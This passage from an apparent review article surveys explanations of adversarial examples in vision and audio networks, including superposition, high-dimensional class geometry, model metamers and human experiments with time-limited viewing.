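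A network with as many hidden units as classes represented each class along its own direction, at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When networks had fewer hidden units than classes, accuracy under attack depended heavily on how tightly the classes were packed. A network with eight classes in two units kept 11.1% accuracy under attack, while one with ten classes in five units kept 87.2%. The number of classes alone cannot explain this difference, since the less vulnerable network had more of them, though its extra units also gave it more capacity.

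For these networks, Stevinson and colleagues could also calculate the best attack in advance. To push an input from class j towards class k, the attacker should change it in proportion to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Projected gradient descent, which uses no such formula, found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the calculated ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0. The data contain no hidden evidence for the wrong class, so superposition is enough to create adversarial examples by itself.

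Superposition and non-robust features may also work together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times fainter, to represent robust and non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary networks dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving the network fewer features to store.

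However, the design makes that outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, several times the highest value a faint feature could take, so an attacker could completely overwrite any faint feature. The networks also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the faint features, unlike true non-robust ones, didn't predict a label.

### Looking for superposition in image networks

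Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that more superposition should make activations harder to rebuild. They compared versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with Euclidean attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders used the same number of dictionary entries, they rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

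Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones, as one would expect if an attack changes many features slightly at once. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

These results show that adversarial training changes something related to superposition, but not that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly and measure the effect on robustness. The proxy is also questionable. Adversarial training might make networks easier to rebuild simply by making their activations vary along fewer directions, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than superposition. Autoencoder scores in general should be interpreted with care. *Feature Superposition in Neural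 Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure based on autoencoders. They took each dictionary entry's share p of the total activation and calculated the effective number of features as e^H, where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the shares. If ten entries are equally active, this number is 10, and if one entry dominates, it is close to 1. They measured superposition as this number divided by the number of neurons.

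If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase was largest in wide networks and disappeared in the narrowest. On MNIST, too, adversarial training removed features from small networks and added them to large ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features. Their datasets and measure differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, and the conflict between the results is unresolved.

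Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in real image classifiers, though only in one layer. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the dataset's ten classes. "Pattern match" is the correlation between an attack's effects on the other eight classes and the effects predicted from the overlaps.

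| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Pattern match | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest networks, the overlaps closely predicted an attack's form. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the class directions. A similar pattern appeared in networks without a narrow layer when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the representation use fewer dimensions.

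The last column is much less favourable to superposition as a general explanation. The average overlap fell by four-fifths from the narrowest version to the widest, yet accuracy under attack barely rose. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, the narrowest networks still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest 15%. Stevinson and colleagues stress that accuracy under ordinary blur and noise did improve, from 50% to 77%, so the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But reducing the overlap in this layer did not make the networks robust. Overlaps in earlier layers might keep them vulnerable, or something else might. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

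Another objection is that if narrow layers force features to overlap, a deep, narrow network should be easier to attack than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the superposition account reply that two networks with the same features and total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics answer that a narrow layer still has to carry more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same information about an image.

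The disagreement is partly about whether superposition is a property of single layers or of whole networks. The reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Gorton and Lewis also expect errors from interference to accumulate from layer to layer, which seems to make depth a disadvantage.

### Explanations from high dimension

A different geometric explanation attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of the space of images. Gilmer and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) by training networks on an artificial task, telling apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is close to a region the network misclassifies, even if that region is small.

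If a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical point is at most about 0.1 from an error, however the errors are arranged. Two random points are about 1.4 apart. An attacker therefore needs only a short step to reach an error, even though the classifier is 99% accurate on random points.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly. The result also holds for any classifier that makes errors, so if it did apply to photographs, it would apply to human vision too and could not explain why people and networks respond differently.

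Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus instead on a quantity that can differ between people and networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from a random noise image and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the probability for the class exceeds 0.9. They generate up to a million images this way and calculate how widely the images spread.

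Their main measure is the participation ratio. The variance of the sampled images along each principal direction is an eigenvalue λ of their covariance matrix, and the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it falls to 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

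| Network and images | Input dimensions | Ratio for the network's class | Ratio for natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard classifier's classes. For CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the probability threshold with a match score of 0.6. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat".

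They also gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters as a description. The set of images that matched it had about as many dimensions as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom", and people see only noise in both. The large number of dimensions therefore reflects something general about how CLIP responds to images rather than the variety of bedrooms.

Salvatore and colleagues connect size to vulnerability through a simple model, in which a class is a filled ellipsoid placed at random in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072, compared with 512 between two random images. The model gives the right trend, but 50 is still far more than the squared distance of about 3 allowed by a common attack budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

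In real networks the distances can be much shorter. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the measured squared distance from random noise to a class was about 600 for the classes with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for natural photographs. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

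People could sometimes recognise samples from classes with lower ratios. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, samples from three classes with ratios between 80 and 140 looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, every class had a ratio of at least 1,397, and all the samples still looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will persist until networks' classes have about as few dimensions as human ones.

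### A fair comparison with people

In the strict geometric sense, the set of images that a network confidently classifies as cats has the same dimension as the set that people see as cats. If a network gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it gives a probability above 90% to every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 directions. The network's set therefore has full dimension, however robust the network is. The human set does too, because people still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel.

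*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) measured more directly how much of image space a class fills. It searched for the class within randomly placed flat slices of that space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed for the search to succeed. A class that fills more of the space can be found in slices with fewer dimensions.

The participation ratio measures how evenly a collection of images spreads, so it depends on how researchers collect them. The human side of the comparison contains only photographs from standard datasets, although people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and noisy images. The machine side contains images that start as noise, which a search changes only until the network is confident. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, so the standard classifier's ratio of 3,060 indicates that the search hardly had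 to change the noise.

A matching test would start from noise and adjust it only until a person confidently saw a cat. Salvatore and colleagues did not run this test, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13, because a few directions still dominate. Blending 40% photograph with 60% uniform noise raises it to about 150, and people could probably still recognise some of these images.

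A human ratio in the hundreds would be far below 3,060 but close to the 250 of the most robust networks. The evidence that standard networks accept far more images than people do is therefore strong, and it doesn't depend on the exact ratio, since people can see that the sampled images look nothing like cats. The claim that even the most robust networks accept vastly more than people do is much less certain.

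The correlation across the 18 networks also has more than one possible explanation, since smaller classes might make a network robust or robustness might make its classes look smaller. Robust networks are usually less confident, giving probabilities of 60% to 70% to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while standard ones often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% is therefore much stricter for robust networks and excludes many ordinary photographs that they get right. The search must also move further from the initial noise when a network resists small changes, which could itself lower the ratio.

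### Where the predictions differ

The hidden-features view attributes vulnerability to what the data contain. Superposition implies that vulnerability can change while the data stay the same, as it did when Stevinson and colleagues compressed the same kind of input into fewer units. It also implies that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps. Superposition predicts which unrelated classes an attack will disturb, such as "horse" and "ship" in the attack on the truck. Ilyas and colleagues' definitions don't describe how a network arranges its features, so they give no reason to expect any particular pattern.

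The account based on class size makes predictions about images unlike any in the dataset. If it is right, a small change to almost any patch of random noise will make a vulnerable network confidently classify it as a cat, and the change needed will grow as the network becomes more robust. The existence of non-robust features in photographs implies nothing definite about noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features also cannot explain why the whole set of images assigned to a class shrinks in robust networks. That argument is weaker, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns may also accept far fewer kinds of image.

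Networks can learn the true classes from relabelled adversarial images, a result that neither geometric account predicts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. If so, the perturbations carry real information about the classes, and superposition complements the hidden-features view by explaining how an attack exploits that information.

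## The view that each model has invariances of its own

Salvatore and colleagues found that a standard network confidently assigns a vast number of noise-like images to each class. These images only have to produce the right class at the network's output, whereas a model metamer must reproduce the thousands of activations that one particular photograph produces at a chosen stage. If people cannot recognise the metamer, the network has by that stage lost information that people use to recognise the photograph.

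Feather and colleagues concluded from experiments with metamers that networks agree with one another on ordinary photographs, but that each network ignores its own set of differences between images. They call these invariances idiosyncratic because neither other models nor people share them. This view is compatible with the hidden-features view, which concerns what networks respond to rather than what they ignore. Two networks could rely on the same speckle, invisible to people, and still differ in what other information they discard.

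### Making and checking a metamer

Feather and several co-workers had already tried the method on images and speech in a 2019 conference paper. For images, the 2023 version starts from random noise around mid-grey and changes the pixels to reduce the mismatch

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A stands for the photograph's activations at the chosen stage and A′ for the new image's. The search runs for 24,000 steps, and the largest allowed step halves after every 3,000.

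This procedure does nothing to make the image look natural. Researchers who use similar methods to visualise networks often add a term that favours smooth, photograph-like images. Feather and colleagues left it out because it would hide the differences they were looking for.

The search never reaches an exact match, so each metamer had to pass two checks. Its activations had to resemble the photograph's on three measures of similarity more closely than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. Among the metamers that passed, small differences in match quality did not predict how well people recognised them.

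The starting image affects the result because the search leaves roughly unchanged anything in the image that does not affect the stage's activations. The same was true of the similar procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their "robustified" dataset. Feather and colleagues started from noise, which does not favour any class of object.

### Asking people what they see

Participants had to name the object, not judge whether the metamer looked the same as the photograph, because a difference that doesn't affect the name should not count against the network. Anybody who cannot recognise a metamer of a clear photograph can also tell the two apart, so a model that fails this lenient test would also fail the stricter one.

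For the visual experiments, Feather and colleagues took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. A participant saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, because one might have given away the answer to the other. About 20 people took part in each experiment online. Someone guessing would be correct 6% of the time, and in the earlier laboratory version of the task, people named about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

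They tested ten standard visual networks. Five had been trained only on ImageNet, and three of these ranked among the top four at the time for predicting activity in the visual system. The other five had been trained on much larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised metamers from the early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages until it was close to chance. The networks classified the same images correctly at every stage.

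Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people who misidentified them did not reliably give the same wrong answer. Running the search in other ways changed how the metamers looked but did not make them much easier to recognise.

Feather and colleagues found the same result for hearing. They trained two networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording of speech. Each network began with a fixed stage that imitates the inner ear and produces a cochleagram, a picture of how the strength of each sound frequency changes over time. Participants typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 words, so guessing would almost never succeed. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and participants' recognition dropped sharply for both networks.

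Metamers usefully show the stage at which human recognition fails, which an ordinary adversarial example doesn't. Metamers from early stages pass the test because they look almost exactly like the original photograph. A metamer from a later stage can differ greatly from the photograph and still pass, provided that people see the same kind of object in it.

### Changing the training

Training with labels may be one cause of these invariances. A network that only has to output "dog" might discard everything else about the image, whereas children learn to see largely without labels. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by representing different crops of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently.

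Some self-supervised models had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but people still recognised them poorly, and their performance fell close to chance by the final stage. This is a little surprising, since self-supervised training explicitly teaches a network to be invariant to changes, such as cropping, that people also ignore. Evidently, this training does not prevent other invariances from arising.

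Another possible cause is that networks often judge an object by its surface texture where people would go by its shape. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered to make texture a less useful guide, makes networks rely more on shape. This training made no detectable difference to the metamers of either network that Feather and colleagues tested.

Feather and colleagues compared standard networks with five adversarially trained ones of different designs and attack budgets. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect.

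The metamers of the adversarially trained networks also looked less noisy, which may have made them easier to recognise. To test this, Feather and colleagues added a smoothness term to the search for metamers of a standard AlexNet. People then recognised more of them, but still fewer than for the adversarially trained version, so smoothness alone does not explain the gain.

Training with attacks on the sound wave improved recognition in four of five auditory networks, with no significant change in the fifth. Training with attacks on the cochleagram improved it more. This suggests that a perturbation budget works better when it applies to something closer to what the listener's brain receives, although the evidence comes from only two network designs.

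Even so, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds in every model. The visual scores probably also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because a person with only 16 categories to choose from can often pick the right icon for a badly distorted image that they could not have named unaided.

### Robustness does not predict recognisability

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual models, robustness and recognisability had a strong rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order), but most of it came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

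A correlation of 0.31 across 25 models is weak evidence either way, because by a standard approximation the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust provide better evidence.

LowpassAlexNet blurs its representation before shrinking it between stages. Shrinking keeps the values at only some positions, so patterns too fine for those positions to capture turn into false coarse ones, much like the moiré effect in a photograph of a striped shirt. Blurring first reduces this effect, which is called aliasing. VOneAlexNet instead begins with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The block has fixed filters for edges and stripes, and adds noise to their output during training.

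Both versions resisted attacks better than the standard AlexNet and about as well as each other, yet people recognised the metamers of LowpassAlexNet much more often than those of the other version. The difference was large at intermediate stages and small at the final ones. Two networks can therefore be similarly robust and still differ in how closely their invariances match those of people.

Feather and colleagues also looked at robustness to unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Networks trained on very large datasets usually handle these better, but this robustness did not correlate significantly with metamer recognition (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

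Brain-prediction scores did no better. These scores measure how accurately a network's activations predict recorded brain activity, after researchers fit weights linking the two. Feather and colleagues compared the visual networks with recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system, and the auditory networks with brain scans of eight people listening to 165 natural sounds. In each case they examined metamers from the stage that best predicted the brain activity.

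No correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. The closest to significance was 0.58 for a speech-selective region, where measurement noise would limit even a perfect relationship to about 0.78. For the whole auditory cortex, the correlation was −0.06. A network can apparently predict the brain's responses to natural images and sounds quite well while being insensitive to differences that are obvious to people, because natural images and sounds seldom differ in only those ways.

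### Other networks fail too

The results so far would be consistent with machines sharing a way of seeing that differs from people's. To test this, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks of the same kind.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers of the self-supervised networks and of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image network. They were much better at recognising metamers of adversarially trained networks and intermediate-stage metamers of LowpassAlexNet. In general, the better other networks recognised the metamers from a given stage of a model, the better people recognised them.

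Some of that last correlation is unsurprising, because it covers 219 stages of visual models and 144 of auditory ones, from the earliest to the latest, and any observer will recognize most early metamers, which are almost copies of the original. Stronger evidence is that the changes in training and design that helped people recognize metamers also helped other networks. Other networks would not have benefited if adversarial training had only replaced one set of private invariances with another. Feather and colleagues infer that it removes some of the private invariances of standard networks.

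This differs from the story of the planet Erm, where all the Nets see GABs and only humans do not. A second network has much the same trouble recognizing a model's late-stage metamers as a person does.

How much two networks differ in what they ignore is harder to say, and here some simple counting helps. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give the number of independent directions in which an input can change slightly without affecting a stage as

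d − r

where d is the number of input values and r is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each activation responds to each input. The rank cannot exceed the number of activations. In ResNet50, the last stage before the class scores has 2,048 activations for an image of 150,528 numbers, so it ignores small changes in at least 148,480 directions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that such stages in two networks compute only weighted sums of the pixels, and that the two use completely different directions. Then 150,528 − 4,096 = 146,432 directions affect neither stage, which is nearly 99% of the directions that each is invariant to. Yet their metamers would not transfer at all, because a metamer for one network matches the photograph in that network's 2,048 directions and is noise in all the others, including the 2,048 that the other network uses.

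Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show that metamers can completely fail to transfer between two networks even when there is a very large overlap in what the networks ignore. The metamer results establish that networks have private invariances that matter for recognition, but not that most of a network's invariances are private.

Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which process items joined by links, such as papers joined by citations, often to predict a label for each item. They kept the links fixed and adjusted random item features until the first layer's activations matched those for the original features. Across six network designs and five datasets, 82% to nearly 100% of the items kept their predicted label, although the new features often had little in common with the originals. For one common design on a citation dataset, 96% of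 predicted labels stayed the same, while the cosine similarity between old and new features was 0.11.

There was no human test, because people cannot read such features the way they read a photograph. Xu and colleagues also describe some of the invariances as specific to one design, but their evidence is weak. When they retrained each network on the other networks' metamers and tested it on the original data, accuracy never dropped by five percentage points or more. This suggests that either the metamers or the unchanged links still carry a good deal of information that the networks share.

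### Are the metamers typical?

A photograph is always a metamer of itself, so every network has some recognisable metamers. The gradient descent used to find metamers might favour the unrecognisable ones. Feather and colleagues accept that it does not sample evenly from all of a model's metamers. They argue that this cannot explain the mismatch with people, since each unrecognisable metamer is proof that the network's responses do not depend on something people need to recognise the image. They cannot rule out that uneven sampling makes one model look worse than another, though they know of no reason to expect it.

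*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check with a different search method, Stretch-and-Squeeze. The method changes an image's representation at one stage as much as possible ("stretch") while keeping the activation of a single later unit close to its original value ("squeeze"). In the main experiments, that unit was the network's output for one class, such as "cup". Instead of gradients, the search uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate lists of 4,096 numbers, and a separate network trained on natural images turns each list into a picture.

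They made such images for a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50, stretching the pixels, a middle stage or a late stage. They also made ordinary metamers from the same 120 photographs. Six other network designs, each in a standard and a robust version, then sorted all the images into 12 classes, where random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Images made for | Stage | Metamers, standard observers | Metamers, robust observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust observers |
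|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 40% | 22% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Middle | 94% | 88% | 48% | 26% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late | 31% | 12% | 78% | 64% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 84% | 94% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Middle | 100% | 99% | 72% | 86% |
| Robust ResNet50 | Late | 99% | 99% | 72% | 89% |

The third row seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' view that each model has invariances of its own. Other networks recognised only 31% or 12% of the standard network's late-stage metamers, but 78% or 64% of its late-stage Stretch-and-Squeeze images. In a parallel test, 25 people also found the late-stage images the easiest to recognise of the standard network's Stretch-and-Squeeze images.

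But "late stage" means nearly opposite things in the two methods. A late-stage metamer has the same late activations as the photograph, so it reveals everything the network has discarded between the pixels and that stage. A late-stage Stretch-and-Squeeze image has late activations as different as possible from those of its reference image, and only the "cup" output stays similar. It reveals what the last few steps of the network discard, which turned out to be things people also ignore when they name an object, such as viewpoint or the number of cups.

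The images that stretch the pixels are the fairer comparison, because they show what the network as a whole ignores when it classifies an image as a cup. Other networks recognised only 40% or 22% of those made for the standard network. These rates are low given that the generator had learned from natural pictures and, as Tausani and colleagues note, is strongly biased towards natural-looking results. They are low even though the images had to preserve only one activation instead of thousands. On this point, Stretch-and-Squeeze supports Feather and colleagues.

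The 31% and 12% may also partly reflect failed metamers, because the search seems not to have come close to a match in the standard network. In that network's late stage, the metamers' average distance from the photograph was 357, while two different ImageNet photographs of the same class are 385 apart. In the robust network, the metamers' average distance was 8, and two photographs of the same class are 239 apart. Feather and colleagues used stricter checks and excluded metamers whose match was no better than chance.

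In Stretch-and-Squeeze, people recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's on average. The new finding about adversarial training was that this advantage shrank as the stretching moved to later stages, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise while the standard network's became easier. This pattern may depend on the kind of attack used in training, because when networks were trained against attacks under the maximum norm instead of the Euclidean norm, robust observers recognised images from all depths well.

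### Large changes that leave the label alone

Another line of work drops the condition on internal activations altogether and asks only that the label stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown with their reversible network that an image can look like one object and have all the class scores of another. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reached a similar result with a simple change to the usual attack. An ordinary attack looks for a small change that makes the network wrong. Borji's looks for a large change that keeps it right:

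‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, f(x′) is the network's label for x′, and y is the correct label. Each step of the attack lowers the loss for the correct label, and if x′ is still within a distance ε of x, the attack moves it farther away.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still predicted the correct label with almost complete confidence at distances of up to 16, which is about as large as the image content. In a small pilot with five people, human accuracy was 85% on the original images, 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At the largest distance, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

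People found random noise of the same size about as hard, recognising 44% of noisy images at a distance of 8 and 5% at 16. The pilot had only 12 to 23 answers behind each figure for the altered images, too few to separate the two conditions. People may therefore fail to recognise the altered images just because the change is so large, but it is odd that the network remains highly confident.

Other networks mostly did not share that certainty, especially on harder tasks. Borji found that a second network kept the correct label on about 97% of altered MNIST digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet photographs, falling to zero for larger changes. Handwritten digits are simple enough that a change which preserves the label for one network usually preserves it for another. Photographs allow many more invariances specific to one network, which is consistent with the metamer results.

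Borji also reports that no defence helped, including adversarial training. An adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attack kept its label on every altered image. This seems to conflict with the benefit of adversarial training for metamers, but the two results use different measures. Borji counts a success whenever the image is far from the original and has the same label. An image made for a robust network could meet both conditions while people still recognise the object, perhaps against a different background or with stronger contrast. Comparing the two results would require showing people the images made for the robust network, but Borji's pilot used only those made for the standard one.

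### Private invariances in people

Feather and colleagues raise the possibility that people have idiosyncratic invariances too. If each person's visual system ignored some differences that everybody else notices, then such invariances would be a normal property of anything that recognises objects, and those of networks would not be especially foreign. Red-green colour blindness shows that people do vary in this way to some extent.

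A direct test would be to produce metamers for one person's brain and show them to other people. Nobody can do this with the method used for networks, which needs access to every activation and to the gradients. Feather and colleagues instead argue indirectly that a recognition system does not need to have private invariances to the degree that standard networks do, because adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made them less severe in networks. This is a reasonable argument about networks, but it leaves open how many private invariances people have.

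*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph and uses human feedback to alter it step by step along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50. A participant looks at a fixed point while three images appear off to one side, one after another. Two are the original and the altered version. The third repeats one of them, and the participant says which. The change gets smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, so the experiment settles around the largest change that the person mostly fails to notice.

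Among eight participants, this limit was higher for directions from the network's first stage than for those from a middle or late stage. The participants missed fairly large changes to the fine texture statistics that the early stage records. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at its early stages than at its later ones.

This result is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that the early stages did best, because the two methods test for different mismatches. Any step along MAME's directions changes the network's activations, so the method finds differences that the network detects and people miss. Model metamers expose the opposite kind of difference. An early stage can easily do well on metamers and badly on MAME, because it keeps almost all the detail in an image, including detail that people cannot see out of the corner of an eye. The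 tasks differ too, since participants in MAME judge whether two images look the same, not what they show.

MAME has not yet shown whether individual people have private invariances. Participants' limits varied, typically by 10% to 20% around the average, but this only shows that some people are more sensitive than others. The obvious next step would be to test whether other participants can tell apart images that one participant cannot.

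### What the test can establish

Passing the metamer test is weak evidence that a model represents stimuli as people do. A network that simply copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamers would be the original images, even though it couldn't recognise anything. Failing the test is more informative, but it shows only that the model's representation cannot be all that people use for the task. The brain may still contain that representation alongside others. Feather and colleagues give the example of sound statistics averaged over time. There is good evidence that people use these statistics in hearing, yet metamers that match only these statistics are not recognisable as speech.

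Feather and colleagues explain why networks acquire invariances of their own by noting that a modern network has far more adjustable weights than its training data can determine. Many functions fit the training photographs equally well, and training settles on one of them. These functions agree on natural images but can disagree greatly on other images, which is where metamers are found. This explains why the invariances differ between networks, but it also suggests that changes in design could make some functions more likely, as the blurring in LowpassAlexNet seems to have done.

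They also suggest that the brain may not discard information in the way these networks do. For example, a representation could have one set of numbers for what an object is and another for its position and angle. A later step could identify the object from the first set alone, so the answer would not depend on the angle even though the representation still records it. Metamers that matched the whole representation would then show the same object at the same angle, and people would have no trouble recognizing them. Training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this arrangement, because a network that must output the angle as well as the object has to keep information about the angle.

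## The view that people partly see what the models see

Model metamers test whether people ignore the same things as a network. Adversarial examples raise the converse question of whether people are completely blind to the patterns a network uses. People still see a panda in the altered photograph, but this shows only that the alteration didn't change their answer. Their visual system may have registered the alteration but given it little weight.

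On this view, people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns and differ mainly in how much those patterns count. A simple model makes the claim testable. Suppose that a person's impression that an image shows a cat has the strength

V + wP + noise

where V is the evidence from the plainly visible content, P is the evidence from the adversarial perturbation, and w is the weight the person gives it. In a clear photograph of a dog, V is so low that a small perturbation cannot change the answer to "cat", whether w is zero or merely small. An experiment can tell the two apart only if it stops V from settling the answer.

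### What a system knows and what it does

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can represent internally, and performance, which is how it behaves under particular conditions. Babies, for example, apparently know that things fall, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. But poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys, so they seem not to expect the toys to fall.

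A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone argues that comparisons of people with networks need the same care. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees the image through a screen and an eye, which both lose detail. A network must also pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say "grey stripes over a swirl". Researchers can give the network human limits, give people the network's limits, or give each a task that suits it. If people and networks then respond alike, the original difference between them was one of performance.

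### Images shown for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made images to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. They had added a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as an eye does, with more blur away from the centre. Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short exposure made people less certain of what they saw. It also gave the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, and these networks have no such feedback.

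Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, about 18 times the limit in the panda example. People could see these perturbations, though with unlimited time they generally still named the original object. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the noise but destroyed its alignment with the image. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the unflipped versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

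People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the flipped controls. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial images in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person working on one pair of classes. In a later analysis of the same data, the average increase in errors was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog. Another condition addressed this by offering only wrong answers. People saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target class more often than chance, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. Damage to the aeroplane image would not by itself make people favour "dog", so the perturbation must have carried some evidence for that class. The bias was significant only among faster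 responses.

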